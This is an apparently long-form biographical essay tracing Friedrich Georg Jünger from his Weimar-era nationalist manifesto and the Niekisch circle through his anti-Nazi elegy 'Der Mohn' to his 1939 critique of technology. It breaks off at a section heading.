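# Friedrich Georg Jünger: From Nationalist Writer to Critic of Technology

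## The war, the law degree and the nationalist manifesto of 1926

Friedrich Georg Jünger (1898–1977) was a German poet, essayist and novelist, and the younger brother of the writer Ernst Jünger. Most of his readers today read one book, *Die Perfektion der Technik* (in English *The Failure of Technology*). He wrote this attack on the machine age in 1939, and its arguments later became familiar from the environmental movement. In 1926 he had held nearly the opposite view, and wanted a nationalist German state with the most modern technology it could get.

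### War service and law studies

Jünger came from a wealthy family in Hanover. His father, a chemist by training, had done well in potash mining and owned a large villa at Rehburg, on a lake north-west of the city. His brother Ernst, three years older, was the eldest child, and the chapter *Ernst Jünger* in *Key Thinkers of the Radical Right* describes Friedrich Georg as the sibling closest to Ernst. Some of the best evidence for their early years is in wartime letters, which Heimo Schwilk edited as Ernst Jünger's *Feldpostbriefe an die Familie* (2014). While Ernst was in the trenches and Friedrich Georg was still at school, they wrote to each other about books and their own poems, many of which were set in Africa, a place neither knew much about.

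Ernst had volunteered in August 1914 and was a lieutenant by the end of 1915. He was wounded seven times, and in 1918 he received the Pour le Mérite, Prussia's highest decoration for bravery. *Storm of Steel* (1920), a memoir based on his trench diaries, made him famous.

Friedrich Georg volunteered in 1916, joined Ernst's regiment, the 73rd Fusiliers, and fared much worse than his brother. He fought his first real battle in the summer of 1917 near Langemarck in Flanders, where he led a section as an officer cadet. Shrapnel from British artillery hit him in the shoulder and chest, and comrades dragged him into a hut. Ernst, who was commanding a company close by and did not know his brother was there, found him while preparing a counter-attack and had him carried to a medical dugout. Schwilk judges that this saved his life. Ernst described the episode in *Storm of Steel*, and Friedrich Georg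 described it in a poem dedicated to his brother. Their father concluded that the younger son was not made for war and ought to serve behind the lines.

The exact day is uncertain. Schwilk gives only the summer, while the German Wikipedia article *Ernst Jünger* gives 29 July 1917. But the British infantry did not attack until 31 July, the first day of the Third Battle of Ypres, and a German counter-attack would fit that day better than 29 July. Both dates fall before what British histories call the Battle of Langemarck, which began in mid-August.

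After the war Jünger studied law at Leipzig and Halle, along with cameralism, the old German discipline of state finance and administration. According to *Pionierskość i aktualność przemyśleń Friedricha Georga Jüngera z Perfekcji techniki* (Citkowska-Kimla, 2017), a Polish study of his thinking on technology, he studied law from 1920 to 1924 and received his doctorate at Leipzig. By 1926 he was living in Berlin and writing a great deal of political journalism.

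### The Conservative Revolution and the Niekisch circle

The Weimar Republic, the democracy that replaced the German monarchy in 1918, had powerful enemies on the right, whom its founders had helped to strengthen. The historian Jeffrey Herf, in *Conservative Revolution in Weimar*, a chapter of his book *Reactionary modernism* (1984), writes that the Social Democrats turned to the right for help against revolution from the left. They got that help, but they also deepened their split with the Communists, which benefited the nationalists.

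Scholars usually place the Jünger brothers in the "Conservative Revolution", a name for writers of the Weimar right who rejected both liberal democracy and a return to the monarchy. The label covers writers as different as Oswald Spengler, who wrote *The Decline of the West*, and the constitutional lawyer Carl Schmitt. It had no formal membership or programme. The phrase existed before 1933 (the Austrian poet Hugo von Hofmannsthal used it in a speech of 1927), but the Swiss writer Armin Mohler made it a standard category after the Second World War. Mohler was not a neutral observer, since he worked as Ernst Jünger's secretary and later became the father figure of the German New Right. His definition gave a central place to Friedrich Georg's reading of Nietzsche on eternal return.

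The label has had critics ever since. In the 1990s the sociologist Stefan Breuer argued that these writers had too little in common to share a name. The French historian Louis Dupeux thought they did share a project, which he called a German "pre-fascism". Bures (2014), in *Fantasies of Friendship*, a study of Ernst's circle, claims only that they had a common sensibility, which is probably as much as the term can describe. He includes in it elitism, contempt for mass society and a belief in renewal through violent destruction.

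Within this loose group, the Jüngers belonged to the national revolutionaries, who wanted a new authoritarian state led by former front-line soldiers. Richard Kühl, in his entry on Ernst for the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, describes Ernst's goal as a "national", "social" and "armed" state that would abolish the bourgeois order and work towards another world war.

In Berlin, Friedrich Georg belonged politically to the group around Ernst Niekisch, a former schoolteacher and Social Democrat who founded the monthly *Widerstand* ("Resistance") in 1926. Both Jüngers wrote for it, as did the trade unionist turned nationalist August Winnig and the artist A. Paul Weber. It ran until December 1934, and Niekisch went to prison in 1937. The magazine's politics, known as National Bolshevism, combined German nationalism with sympathy for Soviet Russia. The introduction to *Ernst Jünger on Leon Trotsky's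 My Life* (2019), a translation of a review that Ernst published in *Widerstand* in 1930, explains that these nationalists admired Stalin's Russia for its planned economy and total state, in which they thought they saw an idealised Prussia. Marxism had little to do with their admiration. They believed that Germany had lost the war by mobilising too little, so they thought a country that seemed to mobilise everything was worth studying, whatever its ideology.

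Friedrich Hielscher belonged to the same circle. Born in 1902, he was too young to fight in the war, but he joined a Freikorps, one of the postwar volunteer paramilitary units. He left it in 1920 because he would not take part in the Kapp Putsch, a failed right-wing coup, and later founded a neo-pagan church. Ernst moved to Berlin in 1927 to help edit the nationalist weekly *Arminius*, which closed within months, and his flat above the Spree became a salon. Bures notes that his acquaintances in the city included the playwright Bertolt Brecht and the anarchist poet Erich Mühsam. Ernst thought that writing a single verse was worth more than representing "sixty thousand fools in parliament", and for a time he put his hopes in a military coup rather than elections.

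### *Aufmarsch des Nationalismus*

Jünger published his first book, the manifesto *Aufmarsch des Nationalismus*, in Berlin in 1926, with Ernst as editor. An *Aufmarsch* is the marshalling of troops before a campaign, so the title means roughly "Nationalism Takes Up Its Positions". In Citkowska-Kimla's view, the book laid the foundations of "soldierly nationalism".

Jünger believed that the men who had lived through the trenches together could form a new community, and that this community could overturn the order that the Treaty of Versailles had imposed on Germany in 1919. In his view, the front had shown that Germans could live without the divisions of class, party and region that had separated them before the war and were separating them again.

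The front community was a political project that Jünger presented as a memory. It is a shaky description of what soldiers had brought home, and some of the best evidence against it comes from his brother Ernst. Schwilk finds no patriotic or religious interpretation of the fighting in Ernst's wartime letters. Ernst fought for personal glory and the thrill of danger, and his nationalism came later. Kühl points out that he reissued *Storm of Steel* in a nationalist version in 1924 and took those changes back ten years later. Bures adds that by the autumn of 1927, quarrels with other nationalists were persuading Ernst that the trenches had not meant the same thing to everyone who had been in them. In 1929 Erich Maria Remarque, another veteran, published the hugely successful *All Quiet on the Western Front*, in which he mourned the lives the war had destroyed.

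Democracy had no part in the new state. Jünger's reasons are clearest in an essay on equality that Citkowska-Kimla uses to illustrate his thinking up to 1933. He argued there that equality is incompatible with anything that mediates between people or ranks them, and that it lasts only as long as somebody keeps levelling the differences. He saw this levelling in church and state, art and science, and business and technology, all of which had taken up democratic methods. He added that political equality presupposes the concept of inequality and never covers the whole of life. This is a fair logical point, but most democrats would accept it and still support the right to vote.

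Jünger contrasted the levelled society with a state that he thought justified any sacrifice. "Let thousands, nay millions, die," he wrote, and asked what these "rivers of blood" were beside a state into which all the disquiet and longing of the German being flowed. Deaths on that scale had a recent precedent, since about two million German soldiers had died in the war that ended eight years before, and Jünger had nearly been one of them. He expected little of the state in return, not even security or prosperity. He thought it was worth the deaths because it gave German longing a form, and that justification sets no limit on their number.

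According to Citkowska-Kimla, Jünger thought Germany had lost the war because its technical development was insufficient and its mobilisation only partial, whereas many on the German right blamed treason at home, the "stab in the back". He had some reason to think so. Schwilk puts the number of shells fired on the Western Front at more than 700 million, and the armies had called up whole industries along with the men. Much of the rest of the manifesto follows from this diagnosis. To win the next war, Germany would have to develop its technology and mobilise fully. That would require a state that could dispose of every factory and every life in the country, and a parliament that had to bargain with parties and interests would never produce one. On this reasoning, the demand for machines and the contempt for democracy were parts of the same plan. Citkowska-Kimla accordingly describes technology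 in the early Jünger as the basic tool of a German "political imperialism".

Ulrich Fröschle, a German literary scholar who has written at length on Jünger's radical years, offers three explanations, summarised by Citkowska-Kimla, of why a young poet with shrapnel scars looked so favourably on machines. The simplest is that Jünger had learned from the war that victory goes to the state that manages its technical means most efficiently. Fröschle also finds a Hegelian pattern in his thinking. Hegel held that history advances through conflict along a necessary path, and on this view technology was the stage that history had reached, so refusing it was pointless. The third explanation is elitism, the belief that battle brings out exceptional men who can go on to lead in peacetime, and that these men use machinery for their own ends rather than being ruled by it.

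The position is dangerous because of that last claim, that an elite would command technology. Jünger knew from his own injuries what artillery did to people, yet he could welcome more of it so long as he believed that the right men would be giving the orders. But the claim fits badly with the Hegelian one. If technology advances by historical necessity, an elite may be able to take advantage of it, but it is hard to see in what sense they command it. Nor does efficient management obviously require heroes, since a well-run railway office can do it without them. Fröschle's explanations may all be true of Jünger, since people do hold conflicting views, but only the elitist one gave him grounds for confidence.

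Scholars disagree about how unusual Jünger's enthusiasm for technology was. Citkowska-Kimla treats coolness towards technology as typical of the revolutionary conservatives, with Spengler and Niekisch among the exceptions. Herf, by contrast, describes an important current on the German right, which he calls reactionary modernism, whose writers rejected the Enlightenment and embraced the machine. He counts Spengler, Schmitt and Ernst Jünger among them. Their reasons were partly practical, since a technically backward state could not be strong. They also claimed technology for German culture, whereas older conservatives had seen it as part of soulless Western "civilisation". Friedrich Georg's views in 1926 fit Herf's description well. Citkowska-Kimla compares his enthusiasm with Italian Futurism and its leader Marinetti, who declared a roaring motor car more beautiful than the Winged Victory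 of Samothrace.

Her dating of his first doubts is inconsistent. She describes Jünger in one place as ill disposed to technology from the start, and in another as an enthusiast until 1934. She finds criticism from the mid-1920s onwards, yet dates his scepticism about progress in *Widerstand* to after Hitler came to power. The manifesto supports her description of him as an enthusiast. But he certainly felt some dislike of science before 1933, because he admitted it to Ernst in a letter of December 1931.

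### Journalism, *Krieg und Krieger* and the Nazis

For the brothers, writing was a way of carrying on the fight. On 30 December 1928 Ernst told Friedrich Georg that they must try much harder to regard literary work as a means of war. Ackermann (2017), in *Writing as a »Continuation of War by Other Means«*, bases a whole reading of Ernst on that sentence. In this reading, Ernst's Weimar books and articles were operations against the existing order, conducted in the language of the battlefield, and they fit nowhere on the political map. This illuminates the style but works less well for the politics, at least in Friedrich Georg's case. He called for an authoritarian national state and was willing to see millions die for it, so his politics are fairly easy to place.

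In 1930 Ernst edited an anthology, *Krieg und Krieger* ("War and Warriors"). His own essay, "Total Mobilisation", argued that modern war draws the entire life of a nation into a single process of work. Friedrich Georg wrote the title essay. Other contributors included Hielscher and Werner Best, a young lawyer who later rose high in the Gestapo.

The critic Walter Benjamin reviewed the volume the same year under the title "Theories of German Fascism". His best-known charge, in the translation Bures quotes, is that the contributors' cult of war was "an uninhibited translation of the principles of l'art pour l'art to war itself". *L'art pour l'art*, art for art's sake, is the doctrine that art needs no purpose outside itself. Benjamin thought the contributors had exempted war in the same way, and so no longer had to ask what it was for or who would suffer for it. The charge applies directly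 to the manifesto of 1926, where the only justification for the deaths is that the state is a vessel for German longing.

Benjamin's second argument is less often repeated but more interesting for Friedrich Georg's later career. He held that society was not mature enough to make technology its own instrument, and that every coming war would therefore also be a slave revolt by technology. The anthology overlooked what this meant for warriors. In a war of poison gas dropped from aircraft, the line between soldier and civilian disappears and courage makes little difference. If Benjamin was right, the battlefield could no longer produce the elite that was supposed to master the machines, and the most reassuring of Fröschle's three explanations lost its basis.

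Friedrich Georg's views on Jews in these years are much less clear than his views on democracy. Citkowska-Kimla does not discuss them in her sketch of his journalism. His brother Ernst wrote an ugly and explicit essay on nationalism and the "Jewish question" in September 1930, in which he called it a delusion that a Jew could be a German in Germany and left Jews the choice of being Jews there or not being at all. Friedrich Georg was close to Ernst and wrote for the same magazines, but that does not show that he shared these views. His dislike of the Nazis does not show that he rejected them either, since Ernst also kept his distance from the party.

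Both brothers did keep their distance from the Nazis, but not for democratic reasons. Ernst, according to Kühl, had two objections. He wanted to train a revolutionary elite, whereas Hitler wanted the masses, and he disapproved of the party's decision to seek power by legal means. Bures, who is clear that Ernst was never a Nazi, still counts him among the intellectuals who helped to bring National Socialism to power. Niekisch opposed Hitler more bluntly, and in 1932 published a pamphlet calling him a German calamity. Citkowska-Kimla puts Friedrich Georg on Niekisch's side, as a man who saw Nazi rule as a misfortune for Germany, though the text she cites for this dates from 1934. The main grievance she finds in him is that the party had profaned the dead of the First World War by using them in its propaganda, which it had no right to do. He objected as a soldierly nationalist, who thought that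 the dead belonged to the men who had fought beside them.

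## The poem "Der Mohn" and the years under Nazi rule

In 1934, the year after Hitler became chancellor, Jünger published his first book of poetry, *Gedichte* ("Poems"), with Niekisch's publishing house in Berlin. He attacked the new rulers in one of its poems, the elegy "Der Mohn" ("The Poppy"), and his reputation as an opponent of the regime rests largely on that poem.

### "Der Mohn"

Jünger wrote "Der Mohn" in elegiac couplets, which pair a hexameter, the six-beat line of Greek epic, with a pentameter that has a pause in the middle. Greek poets used the form for epitaphs and laments, and Goethe and Hölderlin had established it in German. An educated reader in 1934 would have associated the metre with both mourning and the German classics.

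The poppy matters here for its juice, opium. Jünger addresses it as a drug that stills pain, and then asks who can teach us to forget what is base, since baseness hurts more sharply than fire and steel. Coming from a man with shrapnel wounds, that is a strong comparison. (The British poppy of remembrance has nothing to do with it, since Germans never adopted that emblem.)

Jünger writes in the poem that the Muses leave when baseness comes to power. He names neither Hitler nor the party, but he describes a din and a frenzy that pass for enthusiasm, and after a year of torchlight processions few readers can have missed whom he meant. The German word for enthusiasm, *Begeisterung*, contains *Geist*, "spirit", and Jünger wants to reserve it for something quiet and clear. The dead mourn in silence and do not hear the "childish song of inglorious drunkenness".

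This image explains the charge of profanation that Citkowska-Kimla finds in the elegy. Propaganda about the fallen has to claim them for one side. In 1934 the regime turned the national day of mourning into a "Heroes' Remembrance Day", and party speakers presented the dead of the world war as forerunners of the movement and said that Hitler had at last redeemed their sacrifice. Jünger answers that the dead cannot hear the song, so nobody can claim that they are joining in.

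The poem does not reject nationalism. Its terms of abuse (low, loud, drunk, childish) are those of an aristocrat looking down on a crowd, and Jünger objects to vulgarity and desecration, not to the end of democracy. He had also done something rather similar to the propagandists in his manifesto, when he invoked the soldiers of the front in support of a state that most of them had never asked for. His own service at the front would be a weak defence, since Hitler had also served on the Western Front for most of the war and had been in hospital twice because of it.

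So the poem reads best as an accusation of betrayal. In the manifesto, Jünger had held that the coming state justified any number of deaths, but in the elegy the dead mourn, and he offers no state that would make up for their deaths.

Both brothers resigned from the veterans' association of their old regiment, the 73rd Fusiliers, when it expelled its Jewish members, according to WW2Gravestone's *Jünger, Ernst, born 29-03-1895 in beautiful Heidelberg*, a hobbyist's biographical page and not a strong source. Their resignation would fit the same loyalty to the men of the front. The episode is one of the few clues to Friedrich Georg's attitude to Jews, and it reflects well on him, especially given what Ernst had written in 1930. But it is evidence of loyalty to comrades, and he could have defended the Jews he had fought beside without objecting to the state's treatment of other Jews.

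### The Gestapo, Niekisch and the move to Überlingen

The Gestapo interrogated Jünger about the poem, but he remained free. Ernst was also under suspicion, and WW2Gravestone reports several searches of his house. In June 1934 Ernst wrote to the *Völkischer Beobachter*, the Nazi party's newspaper, asking it not to print his work. Ernst's fame as a war hero probably gave both brothers some protection.

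Niekisch carried on underground after *Widerstand* closed, and in March 1937 the Gestapo arrested him. A court sentenced him to life imprisonment for high treason in 1939, and he stayed in prison until the end of the war, by which time he was nearly blind. After Niekisch's arrest the Gestapo interrogated Jünger a second time, but he again remained free. The regime evidently considered keeping a political network going more serious than writing for Niekisch's magazine and publishing a hostile poem.

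In the same year Jünger left Berlin for Überlingen, a small town on Lake Constance. Citkowska-Kimla dates the move to 1936, but Bosch (2021) writes in *Mystik, Hungerhügel, WortMenue*, a literary history of the town, that Ernst lived there from 1936 and Friedrich Georg followed in 1937. The earlier date may be when Ernst moved, and 1937 also fits better with the second interrogation. In 1939 the brothers moved to Kirchhorst, near Hanover, and Friedrich Georg married Citta Weickhardt, who came from Überlingen. He then returned to the lake, became a citizen of Überlingen in 1942 and lived there until his death.

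Ernst thought that Überlingen lay far enough from the main lines for a person to survive a long siege and starvation "in matters of the mind". The town did have some intellectual life. Since the 1920s a colony of artists had lived on a slope at its edge, around the poet Bruno Goetz and his wife, the painter Liso Goetz-Ruckteschell. Locals called it "Hunger Hill". Bosch does not list the Jüngers among the colony's core members. Most of its residents instinctively disliked the Nazis, and some helped persecuted Jews escape, though a few sympathised with the Nazis. The local party leader said that one only had to put a fence round the hill to have a concentration camp. Bosch thinks that this misjudged a largely unpolitical circle, but the remark suggests that withdrawing to a lakeside town offered only limited protection.

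### Was there a publishing ban?

Jünger published two more collections of verse in Germany, *Der Taurus* (1937) and *Der Missouri* (1940), and two books on Greek myth, *Griechische Götter* (1943) and *Die Titanen* (1944). Accounts of his life often say that the Nazis banned him from publishing, but these books make that hard to believe without qualification.

A list of titles does not quite settle the matter, because authors under a formal ban could sometimes still publish. Authors had to belong to the Reich Chamber of Literature, the compulsory professional body that the regime set up in 1933, and expulsion meant a general ban on publishing. The novelist Werner Bergengruen was expelled in March 1937 on the ground that he was unfit to help build German culture. Kroll and von Voss (2012), in *Schriftsteller und Widerstand*, a volume on writers and resistance, describe how his publisher, the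 Hanseatische Verlagsanstalt, repeatedly obtained special permits for him, which allowed his novel *Am Himmel wie auf Erden* to appear in 1940. The publisher belonged to the German Labour Front, a Nazi organisation, and also published Ernst Jünger's *On the Marble Cliffs* in 1939.

Jünger could in principle have published four books while under a ban, but a ban of that kind began with an expulsion, and neither Citkowska-Kimla nor Bosch mentions an expulsion or a special permit in his case. The wartime publication dates also make a ban less likely, because paper was scarce by 1943, the authorities controlled its allocation, and a publisher would have needed a good reason to use it for a banned poet's essays about Apollo. Jünger had certainly lost his political platform, *Widerstand*. Most likely, he was a suspect author whom the police watched and the censors tolerated as long as he did not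 write about the government.

### Classical verse and the Titans

Jünger kept to classical forms in his collections of 1937 and 1940, which Citkowska-Kimla ranks among the fundamental works of twentieth-century German poetry. In her reading, he was also disputing the Nazis' claim to the German and European tradition by writing strict classical verse out of a deep experience of antiquity.

This argument has some merit, but the regime was fond of antiquity too. It staged the Olympic Games in Berlin in 1936, put up public buildings in a heavy classical style and in 1943 issued a selection of Hölderlin to soldiers in the field. Using classical metre did not by itself make a poet an opponent of the regime. A censor could read such verse as harmless or even welcome, while a sympathetic reader could take it as a reminder of a Germany that did not belong to the party. The verse worked as protest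 only if it had sympathetic readers, and it is now very difficult to tell how many there were.

The books on myth have a clearer argument. In *Griechische Götter* Jünger wrote about Apollo, Pan and Dionysus. Nietzsche had explained Greek tragedy through Apollo, the god of form, and Dionysus, the god of intoxication. Jünger added Pan, the god of herds and wild country. *Die Titanen* is about the older Titans. According to the poet Hesiod, they were the children of Earth and Sky and ruled the world until Zeus and the Olympians overthrew them and locked them up beneath the earth.

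For Jünger the Titans stand for elemental force: huge, tireless, bound to necessity and forever repeating the same cycles. The gods bring measure and freedom, which the Titans lack, and the Titans return where people no longer have gods. One of the Titans, Prometheus, stole fire for mankind, which links them to modern industry. A collection of essays on the Jünger brothers, published in 2000, is titled *Titan Technik* ("Technology the Titan"). Citkowska-Kimla reads the myth essays as expressing a conviction that a world caught up in war and technical progress needs myth, and she sees the same theme at the centre of his book on technology, which he had drafted by then. She adds that his disillusionment came partly from watching how well machines served the Nazi state. Her evidence is his memoir *Spiegel der Jahre*, which may be unreliable on this point because it was published in 1958, when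 people had reason to remember having seen through the regime early.

It is debatable whether this was opposition, because the Titans do not stand for the Nazis in particular. They stand for a kind of power that Jünger could have found in any industrial country at war. Other writers used the past to draw closer parallels. In 1937 Friedrich Reck-Malleczewen published *Bockelson*, a history of the Anabaptists who set up a reign of terror in the city of Münster in 1534, and willing readers could recognize modern figures in the fanatics. Jünger's criticism was more ambitious than a satire on Hitler and much safer. It also let German readers blame the catastrophe on forces older than any government and ignore how they themselves had voted.

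Greek myth also interested Jünger for its own sake, so some of what later readers took for coded resistance was simply what he liked to write about. According to the bookseller Schweitzer Online, the first full-length study of his work in English treats classical antiquity as one of his four major themes, along with the cyclic nature of existence, the irrational and the way technology depersonalises people. He continued to write about antiquity after 1945, when he no longer faced censorship, and translated the whole of the *Odyssey*.

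### The debate on inner emigration

Since 1945 Jünger's position has usually been called "inner emigration", the withdrawal of writers who stayed in Nazi Germany but kept out of its public life. The novelist Frank Thiess popularised the phrase in August 1945, in an article that compared those who had stayed favourably with those who had left. Thomas Mann, the most famous of the exiles, replied that a smell of blood and shame clung to every book printed in Germany between 1933 and 1945, and that they all ought to be pulped. Mann's rule would have applied to Jünger's *Gedichte* of 1934, and the inclusion of "Der Mohn" in that book is a good argument against the rule.

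Some writers abroad treated the question as one of conscience. Werner (1947) opened *Germany's "Inner Emigration"*, in the *New York Times*, with a story about Tolstoy, who saw a fellow officer strike a soldier and asked him whether he had not read the Gospels. The officer asked in reply whether Tolstoy had not read the Army Orders. The story fits Christian authors like Bergengruen well. It fits Jünger less well, because he had firmly supported military authority in the 1920s, and his quarrel with the Nazis began over who was entitled to exercise it.

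Kroll and von Voss recount several shifts in German opinion of the inner emigrants. In the 1950s and early 1960s critics treated them, rather uncritically, as the "better Germany". Eugen Thurnher's speech honouring Jünger at the award of the Lake Constance literature prize, printed in Stadt Überlingen's *bodensee literaturpreis 1955* (2022), has the tone of that period. Thurnher held that an artist of the present could be imagined only in seclusion, loneliness and rejection, and that Jünger's work and personality showed this fate especially well. His generous tribute presents a decision made under a particular dictatorship as the fate of artists everywhere.

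From the 1970s a harsher view prevailed, that these writers had helped to stabilise the regime, whatever distance they believed they were keeping from it. In 1979 the critic Wolfgang Emmerich said that Bergengruen's *Der Großtyrann und das Gericht*, a novel about a tyrant, had distracted people from resistance. Even Kroll and von Voss, who reject the blanket condemnation, acknowledge that the Nazis deliberately allowed small doses of dissent as a safety valve at home and to look civilised abroad.

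Since the 1990s, scholars such as Günter Scholdt have pointed out that writers inside Germany could not state their positions as plainly as exiles could. Most wavered between opposition and conformity, and had to write ambiguously to be published. Some defenders go further and argue that writing a poem with no purpose was already a refusal under a state that wanted everything to serve one.

None of these views fits Jünger for the whole period. "Der Mohn" was unambiguous and of no use to the government, and it brought him to the attention of the Gestapo. After 1937 he took no comparable risk in print, and the charge of accommodation fits the later books better. They do keep their distance from the regime, but they did it very little harm. Bosch records that in 1944, the year *Die Titanen* appeared, forced labourers from a subcamp of Dachau were digging tunnels into the soft rock at Überlingen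 to make room for arms production. Readers of the book could have recognised its Titans in this work on the edge of the town.

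## The book against technology, written in 1939

Jünger wrote the first version of *Die Perfektion der Technik* in the spring and summer of 1939, thirteen years after the manifesto in which he called for more and better machines for the German state. No single event explains the reversal, and there is little evidence for its early stages.

### When he changed his mind

Some accounts say Jünger gave up his old position in the late 1920s. The best support for so early a date is Citkowska-Kimla's observation that before 1933 he was already grouping science with democracy, technology, consumerism and a predatory economy. The predatory economy became central to the book under the name *Raubbau*, exploitation that uses up its source. But democracy was still his main target in those years, and he objected to technology mostly because of the other things he grouped with it.

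His letter to Ernst of 11 December 1931 is firmer evidence, though Citkowska-Kimla takes it second-hand from Jünger's Polish translator, Wojciech Kunicki. In it Jünger admitted that he hated scientists and science, and that he therefore had no great liking for technology or the machine, because they served to keep the *homme bourgeois*, the middle-class man, safe. Machines annoyed him in 1931 because they made life secure, and he looked down on that security as a front-line soldier might. His complaint in the book is nearly the reverse. He wrote there that workers become more defenceless as technology advances, and that they crave security because they live with an apparatus that cannot give it to them.

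From 1934 he regularly criticised science and technology. He called science petty, rigid and narrow, and thought that the specialisation it required destroyed the ability to think. His private dislike can reasonably be dated to 1931 or earlier, his sustained criticism to 1934, and his full theory only to 1939.

### *The Worker*, Klages and Spengler

Ernst had meanwhile published the most ambitious German defence of the machine age, *Der Arbeiter* (*The Worker*, 1932). The worker of the title is a new human type that includes soldiers and engineers as well as factory hands. Ernst defined technology as "the way in which the form of the worker mobilises the world". *Ernst Juenger* (1947), an article in the American magazine *Partisan Review*, sums up his programme as the "identification of man with the machine". Ernst wanted Germans to discard progress and the idealised individual as leftovers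 of a dying bourgeois culture. He thought people who had hardened themselves in this way would be equal to their machines and could rule through them.

In a French master's thesis, *Friedrich Georg Jünger, Die Perfektion der Technik*, Marchioni (2017) describes the book as a kind of photographic negative of his older brother Ernst's book on the worker. The comparison is apt because Friedrich Georg kept most of Ernst's account. He too called technology a mobilisation of everything that had been immobile, and he too counted the soldier in an artillery battle as a worker. But while Ernst's worker mobilises the world, Friedrich Georg wrote that the worker is a creation of the world around him, not its creator. He also thought that people who had identified themselves with machines had dead patches, which showed in their mechanical faces.

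Two older writers helped Jünger reach this view. The philosopher Ludwig Klages had written in 1913, for a gathering of the German youth movement on the Hoher Meissner, that an orgy of devastation had seized humanity and that "progress" was withering the earth. Klages believed that the intellect was the enemy of the soul and would destroy it. Spengler, in *Man and Technics* (1931), described technology as a Faustian bargain whose makers had become its slaves, and held that an inventor cares about solving his problem, not about the consequences. Jünger's portrait of the technician draws a good deal on that remark.

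But he was less hostile to reason than Klages. He denied that he was declaring war on it, and dismissed the romantic rejection of technology as a daydream about mail coaches. He wrote that there was no way back, only a way through. He did not say where it led, and in his preface he told readers who wanted remedies that ready-made solutions were a matter for inventors.

### Drafts, air raids and editions

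The book took seven years to be published. According to Marchioni, friends of the brothers were reading the draft by 1940 under the title *Illusionen der Technik* ("Illusions of Technology"). The Hamburg publisher Benno Ziegler agreed to publish it, but British bombs destroyed the first printed copies in 1942. Jünger revised the text, and Vittorio Klostermann of Frankfurt had 3,000 copies printed under a new title, *Über die Perfektion der Technik*. Nearly all burned in the air raid on Freiburg of 27 November 1944. Klostermann published the book in March 1946.

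Citkowska-Kimla mentions only the Freiburg fire, calls the lost edition *Illusionen der Technik*, and in one place gives 1944 as the year of publication. Marchioni's account is more detailed and probably better. In it, a few copies seem to have escaped the fire, which could explain the 1944 date. Either way, publishers were willing to print Jünger in the middle of the war, which is another reason to doubt that he was under a general ban.

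The American firm Henry Regnery published F. D. Wieck's English translation, *The failure of technology* (1949), subtitled *Perfection Without Purpose*, in the Humanist Library series. Jünger enlarged the German text in 1949 and again, heavily, in 1953, and Klostermann has since printed it together with a companion work, *Maschine und Eigentum* ("Machine and Property", 1949). Some of the enlarged text must therefore have been written after 1939. For example, Jünger compares Manchester favourably with Los Alamos, where American scientists built the atomic bomb during the war. He thought it was at least safer to walk through Manchester than through a town beside a plutonium plant.

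### The argument

Jünger took his motto from a notice in a tool shed: a place for everything, but everything in its place. He did not object to tools. He used *Technik* to mean machines and the organisation and way of thinking that go with them, and *Perfektion* to mean the state in which that thinking has been carried to completion and has reached limits set by its own methods.

Jünger begins with utopias. In his view, a novelist who describes moving streets and dinners that cook themselves becomes a utopian only when he adds that the inhabitants know no envy, murder or adultery. Engineers might build the inventions, but no machine could change people in that way. Jünger thought that ordinary people made the same mistake on a smaller scale when they expected technology to give them leisure and riches.

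Jünger judges technology's effect on leisure by considering the whole system rather than the single machine. A weaver in charge of power looms produces several times as much cloth as a hand weaver, but other people have to mine the ore, build the looms, fuel and repair them, and carry the cloth away. The burden does not vanish "on the command of the technical magician" but moves to places where machines cannot yet do the work. By his reasoning, every technical advance increases the total amount of work.

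Jünger argues that industry uses up a stock of resources and that people wrongly count the result as income. "What is euphemistically called production is really consumption", he writes in the English translation, a long extract from which appeared online as *The machine organization gives nothing* (2022). For Jünger, a healthy economy preserves the substance it works with, as a careful farmer preserves his soil. Mines and oil wells deplete it, and more rational methods of extraction deplete it faster. He is good at spotting evidence of this damage in developments that others welcomed. Artificial fertiliser was an advance, but people now needed it because they had overworked the land and could no longer feed themselves without it. Nature reserves were multiplying because nature elsewhere was in danger.

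He supports this with a weaker argument from physics. He says that every mechanical process uses more energy than it yields, so the sum of all such processes cannot produce abundance. The point about energy is true, but it applies equally to the orchards and vineyards he presents as images of plenty, since they return only a little of the sunlight they live on. He needed the distinction between living off a continuing flow of energy and using up a stock, which thermodynamics alone does not provide.

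Shortage in turn makes organisation necessary. Whaling, for example, is subject to quotas and inspectors only once whales are scarce. Jünger concludes that organisation distributes poverty rather than increasing wealth, and that this is why officials and clerks multiply while peasants and craftsmen do not. Machines also require organisation. The crew of a large motor ship have to arrange their duties around its engines, and a householder who installs a telephone joins a network that somebody else administers. Jünger took up the architect Le Corbusier's phrase for the modern house, "machine for living". In a passage that The European Conservative quotes, he pointed out that the inhabitants of such a house suffer from every breakdown in the supply.

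From there he reaches his best-known claim, that the power people gain through automatic machines also gives the machines power over them. He means this literally, since the operator has to move and pay attention at the machine's pace. Off duty he lives by the clock, which Jünger calls the first really successful automaton, and in traffic he counts only as a pedestrian who obeys the signals or as an obstruction. Jünger traces this outlook to Descartes, who separated the thinking mind from a lifeless material world. On this view, there is no reason to hold back from interfering with nature.

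In a passage of the translation reprinted as *His failure to control his automaton with automatic regularity* (2022), Jünger says that an accident at work occurs "precisely where we are human", when the operator is tired or thinking of something else, and that the law then punishes him for not having been a machine. Jünger was wrong to claim that industrial and traffic accidents come to far exceed the casualties of war. Germany's road deaths in the 1930s ran to thousands a year, a small fraction of its yearly losses in the First World War. The fact that inventors have not abolished accidents also does not show that accidents are beyond remedy, since engineers have made many machines much safer by designing them for people who get tired.

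Jünger thinks businessmen are losing the power to stop all this when it no longer pays. In his view, control is passing to the technician, who wants a process to be technically complete and "will ruin even a profitable enterprise" that stands in his way. Germany in 1939 offered some support for this, since the government was paying for synthetic petrol and rubber that cost far more than imports. But it did so to prepare for war under a blockade, and the engineers were carrying out its policy. In peacetime, companies often shelve ingenious inventions that would lose money. Jünger shows that technical and commercial aims can conflict, but not that the technical ones generally win.

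He was equally sceptical of Marx's hope that machines would free workers once the workers owned them. He thought the choice between machine capitalism and machine socialism was an illusion, because the apparatus stays the same. Socialists, in his view, objected to exploitation "only so long as" they were in opposition. He must have been aiming partly at his own past, since his friends around Niekisch had admired the Soviet planned economy. His argument had some merit, because Soviet planners copied American factories closely. But ownership and law still mattered to the people who worked in them. Steelworkers in Indiana in 1939 could join an independent union and strike, unlike those at Magnitogorsk in the Urals.

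### The workers' union

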